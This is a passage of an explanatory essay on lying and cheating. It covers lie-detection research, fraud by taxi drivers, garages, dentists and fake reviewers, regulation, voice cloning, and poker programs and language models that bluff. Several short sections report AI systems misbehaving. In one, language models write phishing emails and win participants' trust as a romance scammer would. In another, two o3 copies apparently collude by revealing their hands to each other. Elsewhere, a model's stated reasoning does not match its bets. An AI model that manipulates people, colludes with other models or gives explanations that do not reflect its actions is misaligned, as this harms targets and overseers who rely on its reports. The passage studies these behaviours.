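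In 2020 the five authors, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published six new experiments with almost 5,800 participants. Signing first had no effect in any of them. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had very different mileages before the experiment began.

In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published an analysis of the insurance data. Most drivers cover moderate distances, and a few cover very long ones. In this file, any distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and none was longer. The bloggers concluded that someone had made the numbers up, and the journal retracted the paper the next month. Ariely, who had obtained the file, denied fabricating anything. In 2023 the bloggers presented evidence of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigating her work, and she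 has denied falsifying data.

Asking people more generally to promise honesty has had better results. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people who played a game about paying tax. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording mattered a good deal, and neither experts nor lay people could predict which oaths would work best.

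### How often liars get caught

At the end of the diary study, participants looked back at each lie and said whether anyone had discovered it. On average, students said that 23% of their lies had been discovered and that they didn't know about another 16%. For the other adults, the figures were 15% and 23%. The true rates of discovery may be higher, since a person who notices a friend's lie may well say nothing. The instructions also said that a lie required "actual deception", so participants who took this literally would have left out lies that failed at once.

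People do worse when they have only the liar's behaviour to go on. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 24,483 people who had judged whether others, usually strangers and usually on video, were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

One reason is that liars don't behave very differently from honest people. In 2003, DePaulo and other colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that most were weak. Eye contact was almost useless, although many people believe that liars look away. The experiments may also understate how well people can detect lies, because the liars usually had little at stake and the judges couldn't ask questions.

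The bias towards belief is less clearly a mistake. Timothy Levine, who co-wrote the American survey, argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. Believing by default works well when most statements are true. If one statement in 20 is a lie, a person who believes everything is right 95% of the time, while someone who judges each statement as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did is right only about 60% of the time. The psychologist Chris Street thinks that people have no such default and make their best guess from what they know about the situation. On his account, they should start to disbelieve strangers once they learn that most strangers are lying. Both accounts predict that prolific liars will do well among people who are used to honesty.

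### Checking facts

When Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had found out about a lie, most described physical evidence, a confession or something they had heard from another person. The discovery often took days or longer. Hardly any had caught the liar at the time from behaviour alone. A liar has some control over his face and his story, but usually not over separate sources of information such as a receipt or a witness.

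Facts also help more if the liar doesn't know that the questioner has them. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues had Swedish police trainees interview mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet. All the interviewers had evidence against the suspect, but only some had been trained to hear the suspect's story and ask about the details before revealing it. Guilty suspects tended to contradict the evidence, for example by denying they had been near the wallet. The trained interviewers judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained.

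This depends on having evidence to begin with. Organisations that have none have often turned to machines.

### A lie detector among honest people

In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated what would happen if an employer used the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating, to look for 10 spies among 10,000 employees. If the test is set to catch 80% of the spies, 16% of the honest employees also fail it.

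| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 |
| Honest employees | 1,598 | 8,392 |

Of the 1,606 people who fail, only 8 are spies, or about one in 200. The employer would have to investigate a sixth of the staff and would still miss two spies. Requiring stronger evidence to fail someone would spare most of the honest employees but let most of the spies through. If half the people tested were lying, the same machine would be far more useful, because 83% of those who failed would be liars.

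Newer lie-detection software analyses words instead of heartbeats, and its accuracy depends heavily on its training data. In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a language model that correctly classified about 80% of statements as true or false. It did little better than chance on a kind of statement it hadn't been trained on.

Markowitz and Levine (2025) had language models play the part of human judges in twelve experiments. In one set of interviews, the models recognised 86% of the lies but only 20% of the true statements. If half the statements are lies, this is an accuracy of 53%, almost the same as for people, who have the opposite bias and tend to believe what they are told.

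More accurate lie-detection software could still do harm if it changes how readily people accuse each other. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) trained a program that correctly classified about 67% of statements about people's weekend plans. Without it, participants called only about a fifth of the statements lies, although half were. When participants could request the program's result, only about a third did, but those who did usually called a statement a lie if the program had classified it as one.

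The timing of the advice matters too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) showed people clips from a television game in which two contestants each promise to share a prize and then secretly decide whether to take it all. An algorithm predicted the decisions better than the viewers did. Viewers relied on its warning more if they saw it before the clip than after, when they had already formed an opinion of the contestant.

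## Cheating by sellers, reviewers and fraudsters, from 2006

In the die-rolling experiments, nobody could tell which participants had lied. Economists who study cheating in real markets can often tell which sellers cheat, because they request a car repair, dental treatment or a ride when they already know what is needed. They then compare what the seller says, does or charges with what an honest seller would.

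Kerschbamer and Sutter, who surveyed such experiments in 2017, distinguish three ways to cheat a customer who relies on an expert. A garage can charge for work it hasn't done (overcharging), do work the car doesn't need, or do too little to fix the fault.

### Bold claims about baseball cards

The price of a baseball card depends heavily on its condition, which professional graders score out of 10. In 2001 they charged $6 to $20 and sealed the card in plastic with its score. Anyone who bought an ungraded card on eBay had to judge its condition from only the seller's description and perhaps a blurry picture.

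Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, followed 1,124 eBay auctions of five popular trading cards for seven months. Among ungraded cards, buyers paid about 33% more if the seller claimed a grade of 9, and 51% more if he claimed a 10, than if he claimed less than 9. A Ken Griffey card with a certified 10 sold for about $1,450, while an ungraded one whose seller claimed a 10 sold for about $94. A seller who believed his own claim would have paid for the grading, so the missing certificate should have made buyers suspicious, but some overlooked it.

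Jin and Kato then bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers with the boldest claims and half from sellers with modest claims or none, and had the cards graded. The genuine cards averaged 7.30 in the bold group and 7.37 in the other, so paying more for bold claims didn't get buyers better cards. Eleven purchases were frauds, in which the card was counterfeit or never came, and nine of these were from the bold group. With so few frauds, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

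Sellers with high eBay ratings were less likely to commit fraud, although the genuine cards they sold were no better than other sellers'. Ratings were also easy to abuse. One seller completed seven sales honestly and waited more than three weeks, until eBay no longer showed what he had sold. He then cheated in 25 of his next 27 auctions, all within a week, and abandoned the account. Axelrod's rule predicts this kind of behaviour, except that this seller built his reputation only so that he could cheat.

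### Three passengers and one destination

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) varied what taxi drivers in Athens thought their passengers knew. Three researchers took taxis from the same stand to the same address, a minute or two apart. The first gave only the address, in Greek. The second added, in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. The drivers could infer that the second and third passengers didn't know the route, and that the third, apparently a foreigner, probably didn't know the tariff either, which is the same all over Greece. The researchers recorded each route with a hidden GPS device and used it to work out the correct fare.

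Over 348 rides, drivers took the two passengers who said they were strangers to the city on detours about twice as long as the local's, whichever language they spoke. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers. They therefore exploited different gaps in passengers' knowledge, taking detours with people who didn't know the streets and inflating the bills of people who didn't know the tariff.

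Drivers could earn more by overcharging than by taking detours. The fare was €0.66 per kilometre by day and €1.16 by night, so charging the night rate on a 13-kilometre daytime ride earned the driver an extra €6.50, while each kilometre of detour earned him €0.66. But a driver can always excuse a detour by saying he was avoiding traffic, and he has no such excuse for charging the wrong rate. In an earlier version of the study, which covered the first 174 rides, Balafoutas and colleagues found detours of at least 5% on 45% of the rides and overcharging on only 11%.

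That version also reported that drivers cheated well-dressed passengers more. The effect disappeared in the full study, which is a reason for caution about other small field experiments.

Most taxi drivers were honest, even with foreigners they would never see again. When they did overcharge, it was by about €3, so an English speaker lost about €0.70 per ride on average. Overcharging increased when someone else was paying. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, a follow-up experiment with taxi drivers, passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay were about 13% more likely to be overcharged. Kerschbamer and others found in 2016 that computer repairers charged over 80% more when the customer said insurance would cover the bill.

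### A loose cable and a harmless tooth

A taxi driver probably knows when he is taking a detour, but a mechanic who recommends the wrong repair may just be bad at his job. In *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), the economist Henry Schneider reports taking a used Subaru to 40 garages after loosening a battery cable and draining some of the coolant. He told each garage that the car sometimes didn't start, and asked for a thorough inspection. Mechanics at 27 garages found the loose cable, and mechanics at 11 mentioned the low coolant. Ten garages recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new starter motor. CTV News reported a similar test in Canada, in which only 6 of 19 garages found and tightened a loose cable.

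The 29 garages that missed the coolant were probably careless, because a dishonest garage would have gladly charged for topping it up. Schneider conceded that incompetence might explain some of the unneeded repairs too.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) chose a case that was hard to misdiagnose. They sent a man in his twenties to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray. He had a small patch of decay that hadn't gone through the enamel, and under Swiss guidelines a dentist should leave such a patch alone. Four other dentists had examined him beforehand and agreed that he needed no treatment.

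Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling, at an average cost of 535 francs. Each proposed one to six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Dentists with time to spare were more likely to recommend fillings. Each extra day the patient had to wait for an appointment lowered the chance by more than a percentage point, which suggests that some dentists were trying to fill empty hours. But bad dentists may also have more empty hours because patients avoid them, in which case waiting time partly measures skill. The patient received fewer recommendations for fillings when he wore a suit and said he worked at a bank than when he came as a student in cheap clothes, the opposite of what we would expect if dentists were looking for money.

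| Study | Overcharging | Unneeded work | Insufficient work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, 348 rides | 23% of English speakers, 6% of Greek speakers | Detours, about 5% of the distance | Hardly possible, because the passenger sees where the ride ends |
| Garages, 40 visits | Not measured | 25% | 33% missed the cable, 73% the coolant |
| Dentists, 180 visits | Not measured | 28% | Impossible, because he needed no treatment |

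These percentages don't show how often ordinary customers get cheated, because Schneider's script revealed that he knew little about the car, and the dentists all examined the same patient. The taxi experiment provides the best evidence of what causes cheating, because it changed one thing at a time and left little room for honest mistakes.

Balafoutas concluded that customers should try not to seem clueless. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013), he suggests that patients mention a doctor in the family, even a fictitious one, which would mean deceiving the expert to avoid being deceived. Appearing informed seems to work if the customer's knowledge bears directly on the expert's decision. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, when test patients in Chinese hospitals signalled that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, the share who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. In Zurich,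 the patient told half the dentists that he had also sent his X-ray to an advice website, but this made no significant difference.

### Fake reviews

Buyers rely on earlier customers' reviews, which gives sellers a reason to fake them. The effect of a fake depends on how many reviews a product already has. Ten fake five-star reviews raise a 4-star average to 4.33 if the product has 20 reviews, but only to 4.02 if it has 400.

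New and little-known businesses therefore gain most from fake reviews. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas examined more than 316,000 Yelp reviews of Boston restaurants, about 16% of which Yelp's software had marked as suspicious. Restaurants had more suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, whose customers already know what to expect, had less of it. Suspicious criticism increased when a restaurant faced more competition from similar ones. These findings depend on Yelp's secret software being roughly right about which reviews are fake.

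Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier avoided that assumption in *Promotional Reviews* (2014) by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site, which made fakes more expensive. Small independent hotels had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their next-door neighbours had relatively more bad ones there. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more false favourable reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. As with the die rolls, they could estimate the number of fakes without identifying any.

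*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, describes private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit people to write fake reviews. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back, sometimes with a small commission. Because the reviewer did buy the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

They followed about 1,500 of these products. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. Because sellers often advertise at the same time, the researchers used a short period when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual to separate the effect of the fakes from that of advertising. They concluded that the fakes had a large effect on sales. After the recruiting stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. If sellers had been buying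 fakes just to get good products noticed, later customers should have been satisfied. Amazon did delete many of the fakes, but on average only after more than 100 days, by which time the sellers had made their sales.

People are poor at recognising a fake review from its text. In 2011 Myle Ott and colleagues trained a program to separate real hotel reviews from ones they had paid people to invent. The program was nearly 90% accurate, while the best of their three human judges was about 62% accurate. Programs may have lost much of that advantage since. Weiyao Meng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people identified product reviews written by a language model only 51% of the time, and that language models did no better. The connections between reviewers are harder to disguise than the text. Sellers who buy fake reviews recruit from the same groups, so their products tend to share reviewers.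 He and other colleagues showed that this pattern identifies those products quite accurately, even without the text.

### The rule of 2024

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024 that took effect that October. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews that a program wrote. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, use threats to suppress bad ones, or buy fake followers to look more popular. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, but for most of these offences the FTC must show that the business knew or should have known that the reviews were fake.

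The FTC dropped one proposed ban, which would have barred sellers from moving an old product's reviews to a different product. It had already acted against this practice under older law in 2023, when the supplement maker Bountiful paid $600,000.

The FTC was slow to enforce the rule. In December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, it sent warning letters to ten companies, without finding that any had broken it. That month it also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing program that could produce detailed reviews from a few words, because it no longer thought offering such a tool was illegal in itself. Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

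The rule will probably deter established American companies, which have reputations and money to lose. It will do less to deter an overseas seller who can open a new account, like the card dealer on eBay.

### What the fraud figures count

The FTC said Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports stayed at about 2.6 million, but 38% of the people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27%. Investment scams accounted for $5.7 billion, and impostors, such as people posing as bank staff or officials, for nearly $3 billion.

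Most victims never report a fraud. In a 2017 FTC survey, fewer than one in 20 had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body. People reported losses of about $10 billion in 2023, but after adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated the true total at between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion. The range is wide because a few large losses make up most of the money lost, and nobody knows how often people report those.

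England and Wales have a better measure of how many frauds occur, because the national crime survey records the experiences of a random sample of people. It estimated about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. Victims reported fewer than one in seven to the police or the national reporting centre.

A survey can only count frauds that the victim has noticed. A patient who gets an unneeded filling doesn't know he was cheated, and neither does a tourist who is driven the long way to the hotel. Official figures therefore leave out most of the cheating that the undercover studies found.

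### Cloned voices and machine-written approaches

Programs can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings, and about 80% of the time listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person. When asked whether a single voice was artificial, they recognised the clones only about 60% of the time. Someone who gets a call from what sounds like a frightened relative has less reason to suspect a clone than listeners who were asked to look for one.

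Criminals and impostors use cloned voices. The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone had been sending voice messages that mimicked senior American officials with this technique. In July the State Department told its embassies that someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

Experiments also suggest that language models can write convincing scam messages. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails that a language model had written after researching each of them online. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary spam. Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) had participants chat for a week with a person or a language model, who tried to win their trust as a romance scammer would. At the end, 46% did what the model asked, compared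 with 18% for the person. The study was small and the request harmless, so it doesn't show that a model would be better than a person at obtaining someone's savings.

Programs may help scammers more by making conversation cheaper than by improving their writing. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that absurd emails help the scammer because only the most gullible people answer them. Suppose a week of messages with one person costs the scammer $25 in labour. If one in 200 people who answer a believable email pays $2,000, each reply brings in $10 on average, and the scammer loses money. An absurd email gets fewer replies, but if one in 20 of those people pays, each reply brings in $100. If a program can hold the conversation for $1, the believable email becomes profitable too, and the scammer can go after people who were once too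 sceptical to be worth the effort.

How much money people lose this way is much less clear. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 adults by the security company McAfee, one in four said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. The respondents had no way to tell a cloned voice from an actor's on a bad line, and McAfee sells protection against such scams. The often quoted figure of $40 billion in American losses by 2027 is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte. Victims' complaints aren't a reliable measure either, because victims rarely know what software the other side used.

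### Which remedies work?

Reputation helps most when buyers can tell whether the seller cheated. In a controlled experiment for *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer sold matching lots of postcards under his own name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. Sellers also respond to honest feedback. Until 2008, eBay sellers could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which discouraged buyers from complaining. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers became more satisfied after eBay stopped this, mainly because existing sellers behaved better, not because bad ones left.

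Reputation works less well in expert services. Schneider's team posed as one-off customers at some garages and as likely regulars at others, and the likely regulars got no significantly better service. Reputation can even reward dishonesty if the customer gains from it. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car in an emissions test than to one that had failed it. A garage in that market can build a good name by being lenient, but the resulting pollution harms other people.

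Competition has had mixed effects on cheating. Rasch and Waibel found less overcharging among German garages that faced stronger competition, and more among those in financial trouble. In the laboratory, however, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed (*Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, 2013). Among dentists in Zurich, the number of competitors nearby made no difference.

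Gottschalk and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which second opinions reduced unneeded treatment. In their own study, the patient only hinted that he was getting a second opinion, and the hint didn't reduce unneeded treatment. The customer probably has to actually obtain the opinion for it to help.

Separating diagnosis from treatment removes the motive to cheat. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study by Fangwen Lu (2014) in which doctors in Chinese hospitals wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only if the doctors earned a share of the drug sales. This is probably the best field evidence for any of these remedies in expert services. The drawback, as with a second opinion, is that someone has to pay another expert.

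Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several rules in a laboratory experiment and found that liability, which obliges the seller to solve the customer's problem, had the largest effect. Neither reputation nor letting customers check what work the seller had done made much difference. But liability, like a guarantee, mainly prevents insufficient work.

Britain makes banks liable for some payment fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the first months, victims got back about 88% of the money the scheme covered. The rule gives banks a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use, which victims can't do themselves. It could also make customers less careful, although a bank can refuse to refund someone who was grossly negligent.

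In the same month, British banks gained the power to hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days. A delay should help, because these frauds depend on urgency, and it gives the target time to call a relative or the real bank. But a patient fraudster can warn the target to expect a hold and coach them on what to tell the bank. In the first half of 2025 the industry body UK Finance counted 8% fewer of these frauds than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses. Refunds and delays began within weeks of each other, so we can't tell from these figures what effect either had on its own.

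## Poker programs that learned to bluff, from 2007

Kuhn could solve a three-card game by hand, but real poker has far too many situations for that. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that lets a program approach an equilibrium by playing against itself. Over the next twelve years, programs that used it overtook professional players, and they all bluffed without having been programmed to.

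### Learning from regret

The program plays both sides of the game for many rounds. After each round, it calculates what every available action would have earned if everything else had stayed the same. *CFR-p* (2023) defines an action's regret as that amount minus what the program's actual choice earned. The program adds up each action's regrets from all rounds, then chooses among actions in proportion to their positive totals. It never chooses an action with a negative total. If the totals are 2 for betting and 1 for checking, it bets two thirds of the time.

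To calculate "counterfactual" regret, the program multiplies the regret at each decision by the probability that the cards and the opponent's moves would lead to that decision, assuming the player did everything possible to reach it.

In Kuhn's game, the program starts by choosing each action half the time. This is very poor play. An opponent who knows the best replies wins an average of 0.50 antes per hand when playing first and 0.42 when playing second.

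Suppose the first player holds the 1, the lowest card. If he bets, he wins 1 when the second player folds and loses 2 when she calls. She does each half the time, so he loses 0.5 on average. If he passes, he always loses his ante, and he loses another 1 in the quarter of cases where she bets and he calls, for an average loss of 1.25. He bets and passes equally often, so his overall average is −0.875. His regret is therefore +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing, so in the second round he bets with every 1.

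By then the second player has also learned to call with both the 2 and the 3, because calling with either earned more than folding in the first round. The first player now loses 2 every time he bluffs. He loses only 1 by passing, because he has learned to fold the 1 when she bets.

| Round | Result of betting the 1 | Result of passing | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing | Chance of a bluff in the next round |
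|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 100% |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 | 0% |

After three rounds the first player has stopped bluffing. If he bets only strong cards, the second player loses money by calling with the 2, so she eventually folds it. Once she folds every 2 and calls with every 3, betting the 1 loses him 0.5 on average, while passing loses 1. His regret for not bluffing therefore grows, and he starts bluffing again.

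The strategy keeps fluctuating, but its average over all rounds approaches one of the equilibria that Kuhn found, including the bluffs. The program contains the rules, the payoffs and a table of regrets, but no instruction to bluff and no description of what an opponent believes.

The method doesn't choose well among equilibria. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) applied it to von Neumann's game, which has many equilibria, and the method reached one more or less at random. The one it reached generally didn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

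### From limit to no-limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share five more, and there are four rounds of betting. Players measure their results in multiples of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's winnings at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

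| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Result, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two players, limit | None needed | None | A perfect opponent would win 0.1 |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two players, no limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | Won 49 |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players, no limit | 4 specialists | 120,000 | Won 15 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | Won 5 |

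Cepheus plays the limit game, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Michael Bowling and colleagues at Alberta ran it on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. They used a faster version of the method, which resets negative totals to zero. In the example above, the −0.25 for betting would become 0, so bluffing could return as soon as it earned more than passing. They could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against Cepheus, so they didn't need to test it in a match against people.

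That amount is tiny. Someone who played perfectly for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would win about 60,000 big blinds, and luck alone could easily move the result by 40,000. Bowling and colleagues therefore called the game essentially solved.

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all his chips. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the number of points in the two-player game at more than 10<sup>164</sup>, so no program can store a strategy for each. A chess program can analyse the current position alone, but a poker program has to consider every hand that either player might hold, including hands it could have been dealt but wasn't. In Kuhn's game, for example, whether to call with the 2 depends on how often the opponent would have bet with the 1.

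Researchers in Alberta and Prague built DeepStack, which recalculated its strategy at every decision. It looked only a few moves ahead and used neural networks to estimate what each possible hand was worth beyond that point. Of its 33 professional opponents, 11 finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Its overall margin was very large, given that a player who folds every hand loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. But few of the professionals specialised in two-player games.

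In January 2017 Libratus faced tougher opponents, four of the best specialists in two-player poker, and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips after 20 days. Before the match, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University had computed a rough strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets alike. During play, Libratus computed a finer strategy for the later betting rounds. Each night it worked out better responses to bet sizes the professionals had used against it. Libratus didn't use a neural network, although *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as based on one.

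### Why six players are different

Regret minimisation leads two players towards an equilibrium because one player's winnings are the other's losses. Suppose that, over many hands, neither player could have earned more than an extra 0.01 of an ante per hand by sticking to any single strategy. Then best replies to the two players' average strategies would gain at most 0.02 of an ante per hand in total, so those strategies are close to an equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states this theorem for two-player zero-sum games. The theorem fails with three or more players, even if their winnings add up to zero, because a player's losses may go to any of several opponents.

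Even an exact equilibrium strategy protects a player less in games with more than two players. The minimax theorem's guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Suppose three people each name heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three name heads, nobody gains by changing, so that is an equilibrium, and so is all three naming tails. But a player who names heads while the others name tails loses 2 every round. If she chooses at random instead, two opponents who always name heads still win an average of 1 per round from her between them.

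Brown and Sandholm therefore built Pluribus without this guarantee and tested whether it won. Its search allowed for each opponent switching among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. It prepared for only eight days on one 64-core server, while Libratus had used more than 15 million core-hours. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against players who had each won over a million dollars at poker, but the standard error was 2.5, so this result is much less certain than the one for Libratus.

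Most hold'em players fold early, so a six-player table often has only two people left in the hand. In Liar's Poker, a bidding game once popular with Wall Street traders, everyone stays in. Each player has a row of hidden digits and bids on how often one digit appears in all the hands together, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or raise it, but can raise it only once.

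In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly by self-play on a reduced version of liar's poker with three or five digits per hand. They used a different learning method from counterfactual regret minimisation, which would have been too slow. Solly's seven human opponents included former traders from Salomon Brothers, the bank that made the game famous.

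Solly played 100 hands in each of three formats. It won 48% of two-player hands with three digits, 55% of two-player hands with five digits, and 54% of hands against two people at once. Dewey and colleagues describe this as elite human play with a win rate above 50%, but the first result was below 50%. In the three-player games Solly won 17 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 15. A hundred hands are only enough to show that Solly was roughly as good as its opponents.

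Solly replaced its bid in about 33% of the three-player hands, and each person did so in about 8%. Experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding a mistake. A second bid can make the first look like a bluff, or get a player with a weak hand out of a losing bid.

### Language models at the table

General language models aren't trained specifically for poker, but their training data includes a lot of writing about it. In Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues' *PokerBench* (2025), every model tested fell short of optimal play, though further training on poker helped. The same year, nine chatbots played poker against each other for five days. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won, but most of the field had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

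A tournament between chatbots doesn't show how good any of them is. Provost and colleagues instead had 14 language models play 5,000 two-player hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. They work for the company that sells it. Li and colleagues later used the same opponent. The results are adjusted for luck:

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with written expert rules | 5.7 |
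| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| Slumbot, the champion poker program of 2018 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| A program that acts at random | 284.9 |

The models have improved quickly, and GPT-5.5 already loses less than Slumbot did. Some of their remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, usually by getting wrong whether the two cards were the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three fours and wrote that it held a king and a queen with no pair.

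The table understates how far the models are from equilibrium. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model loses to it by choosing bad actions, but not by choosing reasonable actions too often or too rarely. Someone who always hides the coin in the left hand breaks even against a guesser who picks at random, but loses every round once the guesser notices. GPT-5.3 reraised an opponent's opening raise only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did. Provost and colleagues found that the models consider one hand at a time and mix their actions too little. How often to bluff depends on all the hands a player might hold, so a model can't work it out by considering only one.

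The models also have difficulty mixing in much simpler games. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on a version of the coin game with unequal stakes and gave them a device for making random choices. The device helped, but the models didn't always use it. Against four of the six, an opponent could still win about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium amount.

The models play very differently against each other. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven of them play 1,000 hands at one table. GPT-5.4 voluntarily put money into 32% of pots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro into only 15%. Grok 4 bet or raised about three times as often as it called, while Kimi K2 called more often than it bet. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips, about three times the standard error of its result. Its win and Kimi's loss are probably not just luck, but Grok's second-place gain of 3,705 chips may be.

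In Liar's Poker, GPT-4.1 and o3 based their bids on their own digits and generally played as if nobody was bluffing. When two copies of o3 played against Solly, one won 15 units per 100 rounds and the other lost 12. Dewey and colleagues suspect accidental collusion, since each copy's bids revealed its hand to the other.

### Do the stated reasons match the bets?

A language model can explain why it bets, which Libratus couldn't, so it should be possible to tell an intended bluff from a bad bet. Singla and colleagues had another language model read the players' reasoning and decide whether each bet with a weak hand was a deliberate bluff. Grok scored highest on a measure of bluffing that also counted whether the bluffs worked.

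But players' explanations don't always match their actions. In Dai, Lin and colleagues' *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a small model reasoned correctly that it should fold a three and a ten, and then raised. They scored the agreement between reasoning and action from 0 to 2, and the five models they tested averaged between 1.53 and 1.88. The best of them, o4-mini, is now old. They scored only 20 explanations per model, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was one of the five models.

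Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation fits the bet, since the model might have chosen the bet for other reasons and explained it afterwards. Sensible explanations of individual bets also don't guarantee sensible play overall. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that a model can give fluent and accurate poker commentary while getting the action frequencies entirely wrong.

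### What players learned and what bots took

Libratus often made overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Newman's 1959 solution already included very large bets, with both the best hands and the worst, but few professionals had played that way. Brown recalled in an interview that the program shocked the poker community, and he added that professionals now all train with such software. Pluribus often opened the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one, which players had traditionally considered a beginner's error.

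Software that helps a player study can also tell him what to do during a game, or play for him. Online poker sites forbid both. In 2019 partypoker said it had closed 277 suspected bot accounts over a few months and given about $735,000 from them to other players. In 2020 GGPoker said it had confiscated about $1.2 million from 13 accounts that had used forbidden software while playing. Kit Chellel reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2024 on a large bot business that began with a group of students in Siberia.

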